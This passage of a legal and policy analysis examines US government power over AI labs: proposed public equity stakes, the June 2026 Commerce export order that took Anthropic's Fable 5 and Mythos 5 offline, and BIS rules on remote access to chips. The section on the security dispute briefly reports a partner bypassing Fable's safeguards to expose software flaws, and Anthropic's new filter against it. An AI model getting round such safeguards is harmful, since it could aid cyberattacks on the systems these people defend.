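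Such a condition would do little about chips exported before it took effect. The department could threaten to refuse future licences, which might persuade a lab that wants to keep expanding abroad. If a foreign company had bought the chips, the American exporter could not return chips it no longer owned, and the host government might forbid the shipment anyway.

Weights are easier to bring home than chips, because the lab already has a copy at home and only has to delete the foreign one. The deletion is harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips but can't use a count to rule out a hidden copy of a file.

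### Proposals for public ownership

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the US government to take 50% stakes in the big AI companies and hold them in a sovereign wealth fund, according to the Reuters column *Automatic for the people?* by Mike Dolan. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax that companies pay in shares, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports. The fund would have votes and board seats, and would pay dividends to citizens.

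Only Congress could impose such a tax. The companies would probably argue that a levy on a few firms, payable only in their own shares, is in effect an uncompensated taking. The government would answer that taxes are not takings, and courts usually agree. A 50% stake with board seats would be close to nationalisation in the strict sense, but it would not entitle officials to take the weights, which would belong to the company and not its shareholders.

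Trump was also interested, but in smaller stakes that companies gave up by agreement. Dolan cites a report by the news outlet NOTUS that senior officials had held early talks with AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, about their voluntarily ceding shares. Trump told reporters there was "something very interesting" in the idea. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a stake of 5%, according to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

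The precedent for a government stake in an AI company is Intel, the chipmaker in which the government took a 10% stake in August 2025. By June 2026 the stake's value had risen from $10 billion to $50 billion. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts such deals with the 1952 steel seizure, because the owners formally agreed to them. The administration bought the Intel shares with money that Congress had provided for chip manufacturing. Owners can also agree under heavy pressure. The administration got its stake in U.S. Steel by making clear that it would otherwise block a foreign takeover.

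An AI lab would be in a similar position if the same administration could restrict its exports or exclude it from federal contracts. If the lab signed an agreement, a later lawsuit would be much harder to win than a challenge to an open seizure, so a president has a reason to prefer negotiation, which is also why negotiation is a concern.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman has said that it "might be better if building AGI [artificial general intelligence] were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. The same article quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warning the industry that taking people's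 jobs while refusing to work with the military would lead to nationalisation.

A joint project would need less new law than nationalisation. Labs could contribute staff and models by contract, Congress could pay for the chips, and the president could approve voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act to reduce the labs' antitrust risk. The main legal difficulty would be funding, since a president cannot spend money that Congress has not provided.

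Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings the same calls for central control, in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That history is a reason to distrust such calls, but it does not show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies. Mike Masnick's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Techdirt, 2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for backing state ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists.

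The conflict of interest is a more serious objection. A government that owned part of OpenAI would also decide which models to test, whose exports to restrict and which supplier the military should use. Every decision against a competitor would raise the value of the public's shares. Dolan also warns that state ownership could drive away private investors and leave taxpayers with the losses. Kalash's answer is to limit the government to small, non-voting stakes whose returns go into a separate fund. This would reduce officials' control over the company, but they would still gain when its competitors did badly.

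Kalash also argues that nationalisation has "already begun", because equity stakes, export controls and dependence on government contracts all give the state a claim on AI companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly places the United States on a "soft-nationalization path" that began with Biden's reporting rules. Both accounts describe the political trend fairly but blur a legal distinction. A company under export controls still owns its weights and can challenge the controls under the statute behind them, while a company that has sold half its shares to the government cannot challenge the sale as a seizure.

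## When giving access to a model counts as an export

Export controls restrict whom a company may supply, without taking its property. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force two of Anthropic's models offline for every customer worldwide. The department's legal theory implied that anyone abroad who gets a reply from a chatbot has received an export.

The rules behind the order are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). A company exports an item, such as a chip or a program, by sending it out of the United States, and "reexports" it by sending it from one foreign country to another. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a Texas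 office, the law treats the designs as exported to Brazil. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

BIS usually controls an item by putting it on a public list. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for particular transactions, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before imposing wider public restrictions. Nvidia received some in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The letter to Anthropic was much broader than any of these.

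### How the models went offline and came back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Gizmodo reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that Amazon's researchers had used Fable to find security flaws.

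On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply and risked criminal and civil penalties if it did not. Lutnick cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried.

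Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian student in Seattle. Mistakes could also be expensive, because the department enforces some export rules by strict liability, under which a company can be liable without knowing that it broke the rule. The D.C. Circuit (2022) upheld that approach in a case about FedEx. A provider facing that risk and such a short deadline has good reason to cut off all users. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which could let it apply a similar order only to foreigners.

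The order also hurt American allies. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

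On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order, though Fable stayed offline. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos with the organisations named in an annex to his second letter, their foreign employees, or its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong people, and found the safeguards appropriate. He also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

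The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, a "significant" share of computing power and faster reports of security problems. It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic would have offered anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

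### Two accounts of the security flaw

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, putting its product ahead of safety, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Rozenshtein recounts that Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

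Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. On the day it arrived, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It later reported that several less capable models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic also said that perfect resistance to such bypasses was probably impossible, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new model releases.

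The government has published no evidence against these tests, and the experts who wrote to Lutnick broadly sided with Anthropic. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the company did find something to fix. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The two sides may also have been applying different standards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes one standard that restricts models that give adversaries something they could not get elsewhere, and another that restricts any model with a sensitive capability. If Anthropic's tests were right, Fable should have passed under the first. The second would catch nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer thinks it deserves more respect than critics give it, because nobody can take back a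 capability once it has spread. It is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, similarly argues that an official who thinks foreigners may be getting dangerous capabilities can stop the export now and settle the technical questions later. That is a reasonable argument for a short suspension, provided the law gives the official the power to order one.

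### Whether the model is technology

The order needed four claims to hold if it was to reach everyone it covered:

1. The model is "technology", or some other item that the EAR control.
2. Answering a user's prompt "releases" the model to that user.
3. Releasing it to a foreign national is an export.
4. The provisions Lutnick cited allow a licence requirement for every country.

ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. Model weights fit this definition best, and Rozenshtein calls them the technology itself. The Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of some weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

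Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it was there by 1996 and did not refer to AI. The law firm also points out that Lutnick never identified which controlled items Fable and Mythos were needed to make or use.

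The department could answer that a model able to find and exploit software flaws helps people develop hacking tools, some of which the EAR already control. This seems enough to justify a control on the weights. But it would have had little effect on customers, because the weights stay on the provider's servers. It would mainly have restricted foreign employees who work with the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that these might include the researchers needed to fix the security problem.

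Even those employees could argue that no licence is needed, because the deemed export rule in the EAR covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Weights resemble object code in that people cannot read them and computers can use them. If a court accepted the comparison, an Indian engineer in San Francisco could work with the weights without a licence, though emailing them to India would still be an export. The government would reply that weights are technology, and that the object code exclusion applies only to software.

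### Whether an answer is a release

The weakest part of the government's theory is its claim that answering a prompt releases the model. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not "reveal" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that by a release BIS has usually meant the transfer of something like source code. A Fable user sends a question and receives text, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code.

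BIS had also applied this reasoning to cloud computing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. For example, a German bank that uses an American accounting program online receives its balance sheets but not the program. Cloud companies have based their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly two decades.

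The government could reply that these opinions are only BIS's own interpretation, which it may revise, and that they concerned much less dangerous software. A hacker can use Fable without having its weights, so guarding the weights would not keep its abilities from hackers if anyone in the world could still query it.

This is a good argument for controlling remote access, but a poor argument that current rules already do so. The EAR define a release by what the foreign person learns or receives, and a person can benefit from a service without learning anything about how it works. If BIS wanted to reverse its position, companies that had relied on its published opinions could reasonably expect a public explanation first.

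Anthropic might also have relied on the exception for published software in section 734.7 of the EAR, an argument the Harvard essay considers plausible. The exception fits Fable, which anyone could subscribe to, much better than Mythos. But Anthropic never published Fable's weights, and it would also be arguing that its customers had received no software at all. It could present the two arguments as alternatives, saying that customers received either nothing the rules cover or something already available to everyone.

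### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best argument for calling access a "release" is distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from Claude this way. Hoefer mentions reports that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos, but the reports come from a single source and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

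Suppose a lab in Shenzhen opened thousands of accounts, sent ten million questions and used the answers to train a model nearly as good as Fable. The department could argue that Anthropic had released its technology gradually, even though no single answer revealed much.

The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Handing over a product does not release a secret just because someone might, with difficulty, extract it. Distillation is similar, since the Shenzhen lab would have done the extraction itself and would have its own weights.

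That answer is convincing for ordinary users but less so for the lab, which would have obtained much of what a control on the weights was meant to keep from it. The lab's case would justify limits on bulk use, or a ban on customers suspected of distillation, but it is no reason to say that a Canadian programmer who asks Fable to check a few hundred lines of code has received the model.

### Answers as controlled information

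Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids the problem of release, under which a single answer might itself be technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use something that the EAR control. If Fable gave a user in Tehran working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the user would plainly have received them, just as if an American engineer had emailed them.

This is probably the soundest legal basis for restricting remote access under current law, but it supports a much narrower order than Lutnick's. He named the models without specifying kinds of answers, and most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with controlled items. The Harvard essay adds that answers the model has not yet written are only potential technology, and BIS does not treat potential access as a release.

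To ban all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, so the only safe course was to stop every answer. The legal question would then depend on how strong the safeguards were, which the two sides disputed. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, a total ban would be hard to justify as a precaution.

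### Every foreign national, from every country

The rule that a release to a foreign national counts as an export is well established, and the Harvard essay notes that Congress appears to have accepted it. It is more doubtful that Lutnick could apply the rule to every nationality at once.

His letter relied partly on section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking skills gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. A Norwegian hospital using Fable to summarise patient records, for example,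 seems unlikely to pose a military-intelligence risk.

The government's best reply is that online services are unusually easy to divert. Smuggling chips requires moving physical goods, but a customer in Oslo can give others access to Fable by sharing a password. That concern is reasonable, but if it were enough to justify the restriction, officials could turn this country-specific rule into a worldwide one for almost any online product.

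Two weeks later the department exempted selected organisations and their foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos. This suggests a narrower order was workable, though officials may have needed those weeks to decide whom to trust.

Lutnick also cited a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It better supports a worldwide order because it is about the importance of the technology, not a particular group of buyers. But in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Republican and two Democratic House members asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. The department could argue that the word "interim" allows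 it to act before the full process is complete. The lawmakers could reply that officials must still properly identify a technology before controlling it, even temporarily.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have taken the more regular route of publishing the technical features that worried it under 0Y521, a holding category of the control list. Other developers would then have known which models risked the same treatment.

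Sanctions might be another way to restrict access to models, since the Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia under IEEPA, the emergency statute that Trump used for his tariffs. IEEPA is separate from ECRA and does not change what "release" means under the EAR. It also protects trade in informational materials, a limit discussed in a later section.

### The Remote Access Security Act

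A bill before Congress would give the Commerce Department much of the power it assumed it already had. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter. It would let BIS require licences and impose penalties for "remote access" as well as for exports.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The use counts only if the commerce secretary determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers access that a person gives or gains negligently as well as on purpose.

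Under this bill, a user in Toronto who sent prompts to a model on a server in Virginia would fall within the definition if the secretary made the required finding. On a literal reading, a Canadian student in Seattle would too, because the student is a foreign person and the server is somewhere else. The government would no longer need to treat a model's answer as a release. It would still have to show that the model is an item under the department's jurisdiction, a question the bill does not address.

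Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. This is useful evidence but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018. The bill's sponsors were also mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

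The department's later conduct supports the same conclusion as the bill. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote use of advanced chips, covered in the next section. The rule regulates the supply and use of the chips but does not declare that remote access is itself an export.

The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. In late November, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still described it as having passed only the House. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence package.

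### Why export orders are hard to challenge

A company with good arguments against an export order may still lose in court. ECRA exempts most Commerce Department actions taken under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Lin had applied to Anthropic's supply-chain designation. Lutnick's failure to give reasons might have invalidated an ordinary agency order, but it was a much smaller weakness in this case.

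*Contrary to National Security*, an article on individual export controls, compares the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies with the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need licences to receive American goods. The phone maker Xiaomi, which was on the Defense Department's list, could ask a court whether the department had explained its listing adequately. Organisations on the Entity List cannot use the law that allowed this, and those that sue have struggled.

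They can bring only constitutional claims and claims that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang challenged the department's decision to put it on the Entity List over forced labour. The mill argued that ECRA did not allow export restrictions on human rights grounds. To win, it had to show that Congress had not expressly ruled out judicial review, that it had no other way to get review, and that the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit on its powers, but it failed to do so. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and also wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic.

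FedEx lost a similar challenge to strict liability in the same month. It argued that a courier could not reasonably know what was in every package. The court based its decision on the statute's wording, earlier cases and deference to the executive on national security. Under older decisions, courts grant this kind of relief only for extreme error or "blatant lawlessness", according to Midpage's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022).

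Under this standard, a judge could think the department had misread "release" and still leave the Fable order in place, because ECRA does not clearly exclude remote use of a model from that term. The old cloud opinions would not help a challenger much, since an agency's advice is not a mandatory limit set by Congress. The exclusion of object code and the list of countries in section 744.22 would be better grounds because they are explicit. But both are in the department's own regulations, and in *Changji Esquel* a claim that the department had broken its regulations failed along with the other claims.

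Moloney (2025) recommends that BIS cite the specific parts of ECRA behind its national security concerns when it lists a company. Citations alone are not enough, however. Lutnick cited provisions, but without the facts, neither Anthropic nor a judge could tell whether they applied.

A constitutional claim might have been stronger. Anthropic could have argued that the order was another act of retaliation for its public criticism of the Department of War. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he was right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government would have answered that Hegseth did not issue the order, and that Amazon's report gave Lutnick a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's speech.

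Anthropic chose to negotiate, which HSF Kramer suggests may have worked faster and better than a lawsuit. That seems right for a company losing access to its newest products by the day. But Anthropic also needed the same department to approve its licences, test its safeguards and decide when the order would end, so its decision not to sue is weak evidence of whether it thought the order was lawful.

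### Legion's lawsuit

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it had built its platform on Fable. Its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, saying the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

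Legion claimed that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. The Administrative Procedure Act claim would have faced the objection that ECRA has an exemption from that act, and the IEEPA claim the objection that Lutnick had relied on a different statute. The ECRA claim raised the main question, whether remote access is an export.

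The court never answered this question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Judges usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is no longer in effect, although they sometimes make an exception for short-lived actions that the government could easily repeat. An 18-day order that officials imposed without a hearing could plausibly qualify, but Legion would have had to keep paying for a lawsuit after getting back what it wanted. The next company to receive such a letter could face the same choice.

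## Controlling the chips that foreign developers need

Lutnick could force Fable offline because Anthropic is an American company that he could punish for disobeying. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, could ignore such a letter. But it needs compute as much as Anthropic does, and the best chips depend on American technology. The Commerce Department therefore restricts the chips and the companies that make them, sell them or rent them out.

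### How American rules follow a chip

The EAR list advanced AI chips under 3A090 and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. The boundary depends mostly on total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines TPP as twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the work of training a model. Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers. Regulators count in trillions, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. Since 2023, 3A090 has covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as some slower chips that pack their computing power into a small area.

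A chip in this category may need a licence, depending on where it is going and who will use it. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for most advanced chips bound for China, but it considers some less powerful chips case by case.

Since October 2023, the rule about users has required a licence to send a chip anywhere in the world if the chip is "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Nvidia therefore could not avoid the ban by selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

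Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so these rules would achieve little if they covered only goods made in the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them:

1. A factory outside the United States makes a chip.
2. The rule applies if certain American software or technology directly produced the chip, or if a major piece of the factory's equipment was itself a product of that technology. Advanced chip factories nearly all use American design software or machinery, so they usually meet this test.
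3. The chip must also be powerful enough for 3A090, or be part of a computer in 4A090.
4. A chip that meets both tests is subject to the EAR as if a factory in Texas had made it. The exporter then has to check the destination and the user in the normal way.
5. The chip stays subject to the EAR after a foreign company builds it into a server, as National Law Review (2026) notes.

BIS can also aim a version of the rule at particular companies. When it put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, foreign foundries needed a licence to send them the chips they had ordered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Taiwanese foundry has a strong practical reason to obey, because it needs American tools to stay in business. A later section covers whether international law allows the United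 States to reach this far.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, but relaxed that requirement for close allies and set limits for most other countries. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

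The rule also created category 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, the same as in Biden's reporting order. Open-weight models were exempt. The closest the United States has come to regulating foreign models through chips was a companion foreign direct product rule, which could have put weights under American export law even if a foreign developer had trained them abroad, provided the developer used advanced American chips.

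The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule was far broader than its purpose because it imposed worldwide licensing and national quotas on mainstream products, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. The best argument for the rule was that controls on named countries push the trade into other countries. Southeast Asia has since grown as a hub for Chinese labs, which supports that argument.

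The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing confusion during that period over which parts still reflected BIS's views. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and deleted 4E091, the only category written specifically for model weights. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had used export law to force two models offline. A future order against a model would have to rest on more general provisions, as Lutnick's did.

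### Closing the rental route

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's chips could still rent them, for example from a data centre in Malaysia that imported them lawfully and sold time on them to a lab in Shenzhen. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

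On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against this practice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a researcher who had never seen that happen before. The law firm WilmerHale saw this as evidence that the administration was divided.

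The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese and other D:5 companies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips they use there. The requirement applies only if the supplier knows about this use, but under the EAR knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows.

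The provision counts several kinds of access that a company might otherwise use to stay below the limit:

- **Linked data centres.** Sites that share workloads over a network count as one, so splitting a cluster between two cities does not help.
- **Ultimate parents.** A Singapore company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Suppliers are also expected to check who controls a customer, to catch spin-offs.
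- **Indirect use.** A Dutch company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese client counts too.
- **Later changes.** A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips must get a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing them.

The effect is easiest to see in examples. All of them assume that the supplier or operator knows the facts.

| Arrangement | Licence under section 744.24? | Reason |
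|---|---|---|
| A Frankfurt data centre with 2,000 H100s rents 600 to a Beijing lab | No | 9.5 million TPP is below the limit |
| The operator adds 300 H100s for the same lab at a linked site in Madrid | Yes | The 900 chips together provide 14.2 million TPP |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt only to rank its products | No, if the supplier files a report | The rule exempts commercial recommender systems |
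| A Beijing lab rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia | No | The chips have not left the United States |

The rule has a large gap, as the Virginia example shows. It regulates exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips in an American data centre. The Remote Access Security Act could cover them, because it does not depend on an export.

BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for any customer or use, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. A Malaysian bank would therefore need a licence for a few servers, while an American cloud company could fill a data hall in Johor without one, subject to the rule on Chinese customers. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI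 labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, attributes the choice of the four Asian countries to their role in smuggling chips or renting them to Chinese labs. He says Brazil is the outlier, though it has looser rules on disclosing who runs a company.

The commerce secretary can add more countries, and a government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a worse export status. BIS applies a separate licence rule to the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

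A data centre that was already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If it continues without one, it "may face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS neither defines "significant" nor identifies the prohibition that these licences would lift. Data centres may comply anyway, because one that loses access to the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

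The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Foundries now have fewer ways to show that a chip from such a designer is too weak for 3A090. The change also affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for designers in Israel that BIS has not already approved.

### What 758 chips can train

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a Chinese customer crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with 758 H100s, or 95 standard servers. Customers need fewer of the newer chips to cross it. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s are enough.

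The threshold of 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the chips average 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job, they perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's reporting order.

A cluster of this size is still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about five months on 758 similar chips. The leading Chinese models of 2026 need far more computing power. The nonprofit Unemployment Labs estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each took thousands of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips running for two to three months, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Even 2,000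 of those chips would be about six times the threshold.

A lab could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres without exceeding the limit at any of them. It could use the chips to serve customers or generate data, but training one large model requires them to exchange results constantly. Connecting the sites well enough for that would probably make them "linked".

### Whether the rule goes beyond the law

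BIS's old cloud computing opinions are a problem for this rule as well as for the Fable order, because they placed renting out compute outside the EAR. WilmerHale quotes the advice that such a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Fedasiuk says the department's lawyers considered the question in the mid-2000s and found that the department lacked the authority. More recently BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Critics can fairly ask how the department gained a power by regulation after asking Congress for it.

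BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, which is a good argument for new sales. If Nvidia supplies servers to a data centre in Johor knowing that a Chinese lab will rent most of them, it is physically exporting a controlled item for a use that the government wants to prevent. BIS has long restricted goods because of what the buyer will do with them, so it need not argue that the rental itself is an export.

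The argument is harder to make for chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents half of them to a Chinese lab in 2027. The chips stay in the same building, and the company still sells computing time. BIS treats the new customer as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR define as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. That definition gives BIS a plausible case, and the narrow judicial review of export decisions would help it. The company could reply that it uses the chips as before and that only its client list has changed.

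BIS's case is weakest when it applies its interpretation to past deals. It now maintains that the 2023 words "for an entity" always covered a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing capacity, and it tells companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals "contestable". The wording easily covers a Chinese company that buys chips through a front. It is much less clear that the wording covers a company that only rents computing capacity, especially when BIS's published advice was that such capacity fell outside the rules. An operator that relied on that advice now has to either report something it believed was legal or risk an enforcement case.

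### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese labs have obtained many of the chips that the rules were meant to deny them. Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, according to Fernholz.

The most direct evidence about particular models comes from the Unemployment Labs study, led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Traces of the pattern survive training, so the researchers could look for them in published weights. Their results matched the disclosed hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

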